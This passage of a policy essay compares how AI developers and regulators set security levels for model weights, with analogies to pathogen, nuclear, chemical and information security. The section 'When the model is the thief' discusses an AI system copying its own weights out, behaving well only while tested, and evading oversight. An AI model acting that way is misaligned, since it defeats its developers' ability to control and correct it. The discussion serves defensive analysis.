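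Supporters reply that losing a national lead in AI harms the public. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls the security of leading AI companies "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Nevo adds that competition prevents companies from protecting the national interest by themselves. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not, even if all would accept the expense under a common rule.

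Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument with numbers. He supposes that strict security would slow American companies by 10 per cent, and argues that the country is better off keeping 90 per cent of its progress as an advantage than losing the whole advantage to theft. He assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. He also overlooks that foreign rivals would continue at full speed.

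**Example – What a slowdown does to a lead**

American companies make ten steps of progress a year and foreign rivals make eight, so the American lead grows by two steps. A theft would wipe out that gain. With ordinary security the chance of theft is 60 per cent, so the country keeps 0.8 of a step on average.

Strict security slows the American companies to nine steps, so the lead grows by only one step, half as much as before. The stricter measures would have to bring the chance of theft below 20 per cent for the country to keep more than 0.8 of a step on average.

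If the rivals made only two steps a year, the same slowdown would reduce the annual gain from eight steps to seven, and the chance of theft would need to fall only to just below about 54 per cent. Strict security is therefore easier to justify for a country pulling ahead quickly than for one in a close race. Aschenbrenner believed American companies were far ahead.

For the reply to succeed, a government has to show that the country would lose a real lead if the model were stolen. The state that steals it must be able to run it at a useful scale and must not already have a model nearly as good, whether its own or an open-weight one. By Aschenbrenner's own account, GPT-4 would have failed this test. The government also has to show that the developer would not protect the model well enough without a rule, and that the required measures would lower the chance of theft enough to justify them.

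It must then explain how the public would be worse off. The country's own companies could keep using the model after a theft, so the harm has to come from what the other state does with it. That state's armed forces might become harder to deter, or its companies might take sales and jobs from domestic ones. Aschenbrenner suggests another kind of harm. He thinks a lead of one or two years would give the leading country time to make very advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. People everywhere could benefit from that time, but only if the leading country used it for safety work.

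It is harder to base an international standard on the other harms, because one country's lost advantage is another's gain. The US government may reasonably put its own citizens first, but a Chinese regulator could use the same reasoning to demand strict security for Chinese models.

A government that makes this reply should also be willing to restrict publication. If it would harm the public for a rival state to steal a model, it would normally also harm the public for that state to download it. The government could argue that publication, unlike theft, has benefits such as wider use of the country's technology. Those benefits may justify releasing an ordinary model, but it would be strange to require SL5 for a model and let its owner publish it the next day.

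Even a successful reply would not justify strict security for every model that someone wants. If one American airline stole another's pricing model, the victim might lose a lot of money, but the country would keep whatever lead it had.

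## Rules that match each attacker to the harm that attacker could do

A regulator can consider both harm and attacker interest by asking how strong an attack each possible thief is able and likely to make, and whether that thief, or anyone it passed the weights to, could do serious harm with them. Under this combined rule, a developer needs enough security to stop the strongest attack likely from any thief whose success could lead to serious harm.

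**Example – One model and three possible thieves**

A model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known chemical weapon.

- A state that already makes the weapon could run an OC4 operation. It wants the model for its other abilities and would keep the weights to itself.
- An extremist would gain a great deal from the model, but could manage only an OC1 attempt.
- A criminal group could run an OC3 operation and would sell the weights to anyone.

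The rule excludes the state because theft by the state would add no serious harm. The criminals are more capable attackers than the extremist, so the rule requires SL3. If the criminals could not sell the weights and had no harmful use for them, the required level would depend only on the extremist, and SL1 would be enough.

A rule based on attacker interest alone would have required SL4 here, because of the state's interest. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic states the combined rule in these words, but both have used its two questions to decide how well to protect their models.

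### Google DeepMind's five levels

In version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of five dangerous abilities. It adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the measures RAND lists for them. It also adds a level, SL2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders to SL2. The additions may include background checks, an insider-risk team, and simulated attacks by highly capable hackers.

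| What the model can do | Level | Reason to protect the weights | Reason not to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources use CBRN weapons, adding harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft or leak could be highly damaging | The attackers who would gain most are unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as RAND's OC3 groups |
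| Help with high-impact cyber attacks, adding harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and changes in society could limit the harm, so the cost to innovation is probably not worth it |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | SL2+ | Large-scale harm could follow | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
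| Accelerate AI progress substantially, as shown by its actual use | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with long-lasting effects on society | The acceleration comes from models built into a company's way of working, so the weights alone matter less |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities | None: the company accepts substantial costs to innovation |

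The weapons row follows the combined rule most closely. Google DeepMind first says how bad a theft could be, then asks whether the people who would benefit could carry it out. The company reasoned the same way in its February 2025 version, which recommended SL2 because "low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" (exfiltration means taking the weights out of the company's systems). By April 2026 it had widened the threshold to include attackers with medium resources and raised the level to SL2+.

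The change partly answers Nevo's complaint that SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. But Google DeepMind mentions measures to prevent unilateral access, where one person can reach the weights without anyone else's approval, only when it describes SL3. At SL2+, an employee who wanted to take a weapons model might therefore face a background check but not need a second person's approval.

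In the cyber row, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model but still recommends no more than SL2+. A supporter of the attacker view would find this hard to accept, since SL2+ is not meant to stop a state. Under the combined rule, SL2+ can be right only if the state would do no serious harm with the model. For this, Google DeepMind relies on defenders, who can use similar models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

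Some evidence suggests that they can. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by late November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the number representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. But a thief can start immediately, before repairs are finished.

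**Example – Stealing a cyber model early or late**

Suppose a new model can find 900 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer shares the model with the software's makers, who repair 100 flaws a week. A thief who takes the weights on the first day can choose among all 900 flaws, but after six weeks only 300 are left, and after nine weeks there are none.

In this example, strict security is very valuable for two months and much less so afterwards, but Google DeepMind recommends the same level throughout. A temporary increase would fit its own reasoning better, at least for a model that is well ahead of anything attackers already have.

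The manipulation row includes nothing about who might steal the model. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and bases the security level on how fast the harm would develop and how well society could resist it. A government that wanted to influence another country's election would be able and likely to attack, so the low level is adequate only if those social defences work.

### Why AI research gets more protection

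A thief needs large data centres to turn a model that does AI research into something more dangerous. States and large companies have them, and states can also mount the strongest attacks. The thieves who could do the most with this kind of model are therefore also the best able to steal it, so the combined rule should lead to a high level of security.

Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for fully automated research. Even that may be too low, given the company's own account of the danger. SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading states, but a government that understood what such a model could do might make stealing it a top priority. That would be an OC5 operation, and the rule would then require SL5. Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt SL4 at this threshold.

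The recommendation of SL3 for accelerated research is harder to reconcile with the rule, because SL3 is not meant to stop states. Google DeepMind recommended SL3 in 2025 too, but its entry then gave no reason against a higher level. The company has since added the point about workflows, which is that someone with only the weights will get less of the acceleration if it depends on how a company combines several models with its tools and staff.

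How much a stolen model would accelerate research depends on the thief. A criminal group has no research laboratory in which to use it. A rival developer has its own tools, staff and working methods, and might need only a few weeks to fit the model into them. If a state stole the weights for that developer, the developer could gain much of the acceleration. The argument about workflows is therefore a good reason not to worry much about criminals, whom SL3 can probably stop anyway, but a weaker reason to leave states out.

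### When the levels can rise or fall

Google DeepMind presents each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and expects its own security to be higher in many cases. For example, a company might protect a cyber model against states for commercial reasons, even if the recommended level doesn't require it. Companies can therefore still treat attacker interest as a reason to exceed the minimum voluntarily.

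The company also allows itself to use weaker security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The 2025 version limited the comparison to widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The 2026 version drops that condition, so a competitor's weakly protected model could justify lower security even if that model had contributed to a disaster.

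Another provision weakens the minimum further by letting Google DeepMind accept security below the recommended level if it considers the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to models with similar abilities or risks. Two companies with equally dangerous models at SL2 could each cite the other's security to justify their own. The EU Code's narrower exemption does not allow this.

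Google DeepMind justifies flexibility by arguing that its recommendations have limited value to society unless the entire field follows them. That is true where thieves can easily turn to another company. But a thief who has to break into a second company may fail, be caught or give up, so one company's stricter security still prevents some harm.

### Anthropic's list of attackers

Anthropic went further than Google DeepMind in naming the attackers it meant to stop. Version 2.2 of its policy required the ASL-3 security standard for models that could help beginners with weapons or automate a junior researcher's work. The standard came with a list of attackers, and Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against those in scope.

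| In scope for ASL-3 | Out of scope for ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, who break into systems for political reasons | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker |
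| Terrorist organisations | Insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees without such access | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

Like RAND's scale, ASL-3 classifies attacks by the operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same state can appear in both columns. ASL-3 should stop a state's hackers if they send the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but it does not cover an attack on Anthropic that they spend months designing.

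Anthropic left out targeted state operations and the ten or so elite groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Once a model needed ASL-3, Anthropic had to run this second round of tests to check that the model was still well below the next thresholds, which covered help to state weapons programmes and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. If it was not, Anthropic would have to use stronger safeguards. The omission depended on how much the model could help those attackers do harm, whether or not they wanted to steal it.

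This applies the combined rule more carefully than a fixed list of dangerous attackers does, but it still covers only the harm the thieves themselves could do. A state that has no use for a model that helps beginners make weapons may still lose its stolen copy to someone who would use it for that.

### Employees with access

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered. The only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision to a footnote.

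The footnote counts an insider as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if he has continuous access to the systems that process weights or can ask for temporary access. ASL-3 would therefore cover an accountant who tried to get at the weights but not an engineer who worked with them every day. RAND's OC3 includes insiders with significant access, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

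Anthropic gave two reasons, which it repeats in the list of changes at the end of its current policy. First, the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. Second, the research threshold generally concerned AI systems that sabotage the company from inside, which does not require stealing weights.

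The first reason is mistaken because a few thieves can give the model to many people. One engineer who publishes the weights gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak on its own servers, but not in copies that other people have downloaded.

**Example – A small chance for each employee**

Suppose two hundred employees have access to the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing and publishing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 2 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over five years.

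Whether 2 per cent is a lot depends on the harm. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a serious jailbreak was much more likely in the same year. It would then have to compare how long each would last, and a published model stays available permanently.

The second reason leaves unclear why the research threshold required a security standard against theft if the danger at that threshold did not depend on theft. The threshold may have required one because the same controls also limit what an AI system can do inside the company.

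Attackers outside the scope of ASL-3 may still face considerable obstacles. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would require several people to authorise access to the weights, grant access only temporarily and plant fake weights to detect intruders. These measures make theft by an engineer harder, but because engineers are out of scope, Anthropic did not have to show that the measures were strong enough to stop them.

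### Policy 3.4 and attackers outside a safety regime

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It kept the term ASL for its existing safeguards but stopped defining future levels by lists of controls. The new policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its safety and which attackers that argument should cover. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still used that version in November.

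The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Of the industry recommendations, Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The industry recommendation for a model that helps beginners make known chemical or biological weapons is to guard against opportunistic theft. Two thresholds call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4": when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and when a model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

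SL4 is only an estimate, because Anthropic wants developers to prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This exemption follows from the combined rule, because a state that applied the developer's safeguards to a stolen model would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe with it.

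**Example – Two countries inside an agreement and one outside**

Countries A and B agree on strict safeguards for AI, and inspectors check the developers in both. Country C refuses to join. B could run an OC4 operation against a developer in A, while C could run only an OC3 one.

Under Anthropic's approach, A's developer has to stop C but not B, so SL3 may be enough. If B left the agreement, the requirement would rise to SL4, even though the model and B's hackers had not changed.

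Someone who sets security by attacker interest would want SL4 in both cases, because B still has much to gain. The agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors can check the models they know about, but a spy agency would hide a stolen copy from them. To be credible in the sense Anthropic needs, the agreement would have to bind the agencies that steal models as well as the companies that build them. B could also lose its copy to someone outside the agreement.

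### The dispute over the research threshold

By November 2026 the research threshold was no longer hypothetical. One way to reach it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

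Anthropic and the evaluator METR disagreed about how close the company had come to the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. After seeing a private version of the report and other unpublished data, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

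Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. In a safety assessment published a day earlier, it had said that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check what it told the regulator.

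Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least ASL-4, meaning protection against theft by states. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to less when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and to record and analyse all critical work on AI development. Version 3.4 mentions SL4 only in its recommendation for the industry. Anthropic does promise that if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety case, and that if all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will match them.

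Mathur reports that Anthropic nevertheless postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began to replace outside suppliers' software with its own. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't tell from these measures whether Anthropic could now stop a targeted state operation. The industry recommendation would require that ability as long as such states remain outside a safety regime.

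### Where the current policies differ

The two companies' current documents cover overlapping abilities, but they don't lead to the same security.

| What the model can do | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry (July 2026) | Anthropic's own plan (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with few resources or basic training use known weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
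| Replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
| Help with severe cyber attacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| Accelerate AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4, if progress doubles | Research on stronger security, and monitoring of internal AI development |
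| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | The same as for accelerating AI research |

The largest disagreement is about accelerated research. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, which is close to Anthropic's definition. Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for this, which in practice means planning for criminals and insiders. Anthropic now recommends about SL4, which means planning for states.

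Microsoft's protection, which METR described in 2025, targets cybercrime groups and insiders, similar to the attackers SL2+ covers. But Microsoft applied it to high-risk models in general, whereas Google DeepMind explains for each ability why it doesn't set a higher security level.

### When the model is the thief

An AI system that works inside a company might copy its own weights to an outside computer. Google DeepMind notes that its security measures also protect against this. It uses RAND's security levels here because it knows of no better reference, though it acknowledges that RAND did not design them for this case.

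RAND's categories are a poor fit for a model as the attacker, because they classify an attack by the people, time, money and access behind it. A model has no budget or staff, but it may run as thousands of copies and already have permission to use the company's computers. Background checks are useless against it, but limits on how much data can leave the building work against both a model and a human thief, since either has to move a very large file.

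The combined rule also works differently when the attacker is the model itself. A developer has to estimate the intentions and skills of human thieves it has never met, but it can test its own model for both. However, a capable model may recognise the tests and behave well during them. The skills a model needs to escape unnoticed would also help it do harm afterwards, so any improvement in them makes an attack stronger and its consequences worse.

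Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for models that understand their situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that they might seriously undermine human control. It recommends no minimum security level on RAND's scale for these models, although this ability is the most relevant to self-theft. The company periodically reviews the risk, judges whether existing security is adequate, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if the risk from internal use is too high.

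The first version of Anthropic's policy called for stronger security if a model had a related ability, to copy itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first considered, made ASL-3 necessary. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to use AI to search its internal records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by misaligned models, whose goals conflict with those of their developers.

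The EU Code takes the simplest approach and requires signatories to guard against the model as one of their insiders. This is a sensible minimum, but a signatory that relied on vetting and the fear of dismissal to control its human insiders would need different measures for a model.

### Whether those who gain most can steal the model

Google DeepMind's level for weapons models depends on the claim that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of a serious attack on its weights. This claim has some merit. An OC3 operation by outsiders takes up to ten experienced security professionals and several months, and a small group that wants to make a chemical weapon probably does not have the people or skills to break into a data centre, even if its members are skilled chemists.

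The claim is weaker for groups with more money. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. RAND's upper limit for an OC3 operation is $1 million, so such a team could afford to hire hackers. Google DeepMind's threshold now includes attackers with medium resources, and SL2+ is less of an obstacle to those nearer the top of that range.

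A group with no money might instead find a sympathiser on the developer's staff, or use AI to attack. If Anthropic could use AI to find 18,000 security issues in its own systems, attackers with similar tools might find some that other companies have not yet fixed. RAND set its limits on people and money in 2024, when one person with a few thousand dollars could do much less.

The most serious problem is that the people who gain most from a model don't have to steal it themselves. They can buy it from a thief, download it after a leak or take it from a state that guards it badly. Google DeepMind mentions that a leak could be highly damaging, but its reason for stopping at SL2+ concerns only the final user's abilities.

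**Example – Three ways for terrorists to get a model**

If a terrorist group held a certain model, it would cause €10 billion of harm on average.

- The group has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the weights itself. The average harm from this is €10 million.
- Criminals have a 5 per cent chance of stealing them and, if they succeed, a 10 per cent chance of selling them to the group. The average harm is €50 million.
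- A state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing them, and its copy has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the group. The average harm is again €50 million.

A developer that considered only the terrorists' own skills would count €10 million of harm and miss the other €100 million. Raising security to SL3 might cut the criminals' chance of success from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which would prevent €40 million of harm on average, but it would do little to stop the state.

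The example also shows when a developer can safely leave states out. If a state's copy had only a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the terrorists, the average harm by that route would be €5 million, less than the harm from the terrorists' own attempts. At 1 per cent, the state is as dangerous as the criminals, even though it neither wants to use the weapon nor intends to share the model.

The combined rule can deal with this if the second question covers everyone who might end up with the weights. But the answer then depends on how often thieves sell, publish or lose what they steal, which neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic estimates in its policy. If onward leaks are common, a theft by almost any capable attacker could lead to a weapons model reaching dangerous people, and a developer would need protection against states even when those states had nothing to gain from the weapon.

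## How pathogen, nuclear, chemical and information security choose a level

Most security rules for laboratories, nuclear sites, chemical plants and government offices start from the harm that a theft or break-in could cause. They differ in when they consider the attacker and in how much that changes the required level of security.

### Pathogens

A laboratory that works with a dangerous organism has to prevent both accidental infections (biosafety) and theft (biosecurity). The US government regulates both for "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations, *42 CFR Part 73*, cover security and biosafety in separate sections.

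Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and depend on the danger of the organism and of the work. A procedure that sprays fine droplets into the air may need a higher level than a routine test on the same sample. The level doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to steal the organism, because it could accidentally infect a technician either way.

Protection against theft follows other criteria. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Biorisk management* (2006) used the term "valuable biological materials" for materials that need control and protection because of their economic or historical value, their potential to cause harm, or both. A harmless vaccine strain and a deadly virus could both qualify, so the term would cover the biological equivalents of both the airline's pricing model and the university's virus model. But it doesn't settle how much protection each deserves, and under it owners as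 well as regulators can decide that a material needs protecting. WHO's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on harm. It covers "high-consequence material" and "biosecurity-relevant material", according to the EU Global Threats programme's *WHO Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024).

The US government applies a stricter test to the pathogens and toxins it guards most closely. In the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), HHS gave "Tier 1" status to the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold these agents have extra duties, such as assessing staff before giving them access. In 2011, a federal panel had proposed 11 agents for the tier, according to Occupational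 Health & Safety's *Federal Panel Selects Tier 1 Agents* (2011).

Wikipedia's *Select Agent Program* lists four criteria for Tier 1. Three concern the agent itself: whether it could cause mass casualties or economic devastation, how easily it spreads between people, and how small a dose can infect someone. The fourth is whether anyone has used it as a weapon or is now interested in doing so.

**Example – Lassa virus and botulinum toxin**

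US guidance recommends biosafety level 4, the highest, for work with Lassa virus, which can infect laboratory staff and cause a fatal fever. Level 2 is enough for most work with botulinum toxin, which is extremely poisonous but cannot spread from person to person.

Washington and Lee University's *Appendix G* places botulinum toxin, but not Lassa virus, in Tier 1. The toxin therefore needs more protection against theft than the virus does, even though it needs less protection against accidents.

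Tier 1 resembles the combined rule, because an agent needs both a high risk of misuse and severe consequences to qualify. However, the regulations leave the choice of which attackers to stop to each laboratory, which must base its security plan on a risk assessment of its own site.

When officials review the wider list, they also consider how easily someone could produce an agent and whether treatments exist, according to a more recent notice in the Federal Register. Treatments reduce the harm a thief could do. Google DeepMind similarly expects software fixes to reduce the harm from a stolen model with cyber capabilities.

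### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a graded approach to protecting nuclear material, in which a state adjusts protection to the current threat, the attractiveness and nature of the material, and the consequences of theft or sabotage. This recommendation appears in the agency's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection* (2011), the fifth revision of a document known as INFCIRC/225.

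To decide how strongly to protect nuclear material from theft, the state starts with a table that sorts the material into three categories, of which Category I needs the strongest protection. The categories depend on the material's type and quantity because a thief could use it to build a nuclear explosive. The table doesn't apply to sabotage, since an attacker could spread radiation with material that is useless for a bomb.

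The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses such a table in its export rules (*Appendix M to Part 110*). Two kilograms of unirradiated uranium-233, a form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, fall into Category I, while uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent stays in Category III in any quantity. The table treats highly irradiated material separately. Without shielding, this material delivers more than one gray of radiation an hour at a distance of one metre, enough to make a thief seriously ill within a few hours.

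The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, also considers the form of the material. It assigns each material an "attractiveness level". *Graded safeguards*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory and DOE, describes this as attractiveness "with respect to use in a nuclear explosive device". Level A is for assembled weapons, B for pure products such as metal, C for high-grade materials such as oxides, D for low-grade materials and E for everything else. The level and the quantity together determine which of four categories the material belongs to.

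**Example – The same uranium in two forms**

A thief could shape uranium-233 metal into a bomb part fairly directly, but would first have to convert uranium-233 oxide into metal chemically. Under the quantity thresholds the US Department of Energy has long used, the same amount of uranium-233 can therefore fall into different security categories depending on its form.

| Unirradiated uranium-233 | International table | DOE, as metal | DOE, as oxide |
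|---|---|---|---|
| 7 kg | I | I | I |
| 3 kg | I | I | II |
| 1 kg | II | II | III |
| 100 g | III | IV | IV |

Attractiveness in this sense measures how useful the material is for a weapon, including how much work a thief would still have to do to make one, rather than what a buyer would pay. Plutonium-238 is scarce and very expensive because space agencies use it to power distant probes. Yet the international table leaves out plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, because it gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb.

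Price can still matter for record-keeping. An older DOE order required control and accountability to match the "economic and strategic value" of nuclear materials. A site could keep careful track of an expensive isotope without guarding it as heavily as bomb material.

Governments consider the attacker separately, through a design basis threat, which describes the insiders and outsiders a site must be able to stop, including their likely numbers, equipment and skills. The IAEA added the idea to its recommendations in 1999, according to the Australian foreign ministry's history of them, *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*. Revision 5 of the recommendations calls for a design basis threat for Category I material. Governments therefore decide which sites must meet the strictest standard by how useful their material is for a bomb. They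 use what they know about attackers to decide what that standard must withstand, so operators don't have to guess which foreign services or terrorist groups might want their uranium.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has for many years considered both the harm of theft and the interest of attackers when setting security. An older DOE order required officials to consider the threat, the target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, but to grade protection by the asset's importance or the impact of its loss. In August 2026 DOE approved *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order that moves protection of its high-consequence nuclear material towards a "risk-based" approach, partly to match money and staff more closely to the risk.

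### Chemicals

From 2007 to 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme. Any site that held at least a threshold quantity of one of 322 chemicals had to report it. DHS then placed the most dangerous sites in four tiers, with Tier 1 for the highest risk.

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the tiers. DHS had reviewed about 40,000 sites and judged about 4,400 high-risk. It had given 3,495 of these a final tier, with only 117 in Tier 1 and 1,932 in Tier 4. For about 90 per cent of the sites with a final tier, DHS assigned the tier because someone might steal or divert their chemicals, and for the rest because of possible release or sabotage.

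**Example – Fifteen pounds or ten thousand**

A site had to report butane if it held at least 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg), because the gas could burn if someone released it there. For oxygen difluoride the threshold was 15 pounds (about 7 kg), because a thief could use it as a weapon.

Suppose a site held 20 pounds of oxygen difluoride. DHS would assume that a terrorist had obtained the chemical and used it elsewhere in the most harmful way, estimate the casualties, and set the tier from the resulting score. In 2013, the score would not have depended on how many people were likely to attempt the theft or how good the site's locks were.

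CFATS was supposed to count more than this. Under both the national infrastructure plan and the programme's own rule, DHS had to consider consequence (the harm a successful attack would do), threat (the likelihood of an attack) and vulnerability (the likelihood that an attack would succeed). GAO found that the department had left out part or all of each:

- For consequence, it counted only human casualties and ignored economic damage.
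- For threat, it used five-year-old data for the sites with release or sabotage risks, and none for the 90 per cent with theft risks.
- For vulnerability, it treated every site as equally easy to attack, because it did not trust the information that owners supplied about their own security.

DHS had no document explaining why it had left threat out of the theft scores. Officials said that a threat analysis might cost more than it was worth, and that they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical. GAO rejected the second reason because DHS counted threat in its sabotage scores, which also assumed an attack at an unknown place.

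Leaving threat out of the assessment doesn't matter if every site faces the same threat, because the sites with the worst consequences would still have the highest risk. If threat varies between sites, leaving it out can rank them in the wrong order.

**Example – Two plants in the wrong order**

A theft from plant A would lead to 1,000 deaths, and thieves attempt one every 200 years on average. A theft from plant B would lead to 200 deaths, but thieves attempt one every ten years. Half of all attempts succeed.

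Plant A's risk is 1,000 × 1/200 × 1/2, or 2.5 deaths a year on average. Plant B's is 200 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 10. A ranking by consequence alone puts plant A first, although plant B is four times as risky.

Ignoring vulnerability was easier to defend than ignoring threat, because a required level should reflect how much protection something needs, not how much it already has. If a site dropped to a lower tier as soon as it built a better fence, it might no longer have to maintain the fence.

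DHS later revised its scoring of all three elements. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reported that the department had used the new method on 29,195 sites and judged 3,500 of them to be high-risk. But DHS still didn't measure how much sites' vulnerability fell after it inspected their security measures. Earlier, in 2013, GAO had estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review a backlog of about 3,120 security plans.

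Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate never considered the bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains. Senator Rand Paul blocked renewal because he thought the programme duplicated other federal ones. He also reportedly said that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Urges Congress to Reauthorize Key Chemical Security Program* (2023).

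The harm view relies on the same incentive to protect models that are valuable but harmless. Paul applied this incentive argument to materials that could kill people outside the company, where the incentive is weakest. A company also needs information to act on the incentive. Under CFATS, DHS continuously checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist. Site owners cannot see that list, so they cannot run these checks themselves.

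GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reported that owners of high-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security they need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that had run the programme, had not assessed how the programme's lapse affected security. Companies told the agency that the lapse posed a significant risk. CISA offers voluntary help, but its active staff supporting chemical security work fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the programme had still not been restored three years after it lapsed.

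### Information systems

US government agencies rate their computer systems under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2004. An agency rates the impact of three kinds of loss as low, moderate or high: loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes it) and availability (nobody can use it). The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall category.

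**Example – A benefits database**

An agency stores claimants' medical details. A leak would seriously harm some claimants, so the agency rates confidentiality as moderate. Altered records could stop payments, so it rates integrity as moderate too. Staff could work on paper for a day or two, so it rates availability as low. The system's overall category is moderate, regardless of how much interest hackers have in it.

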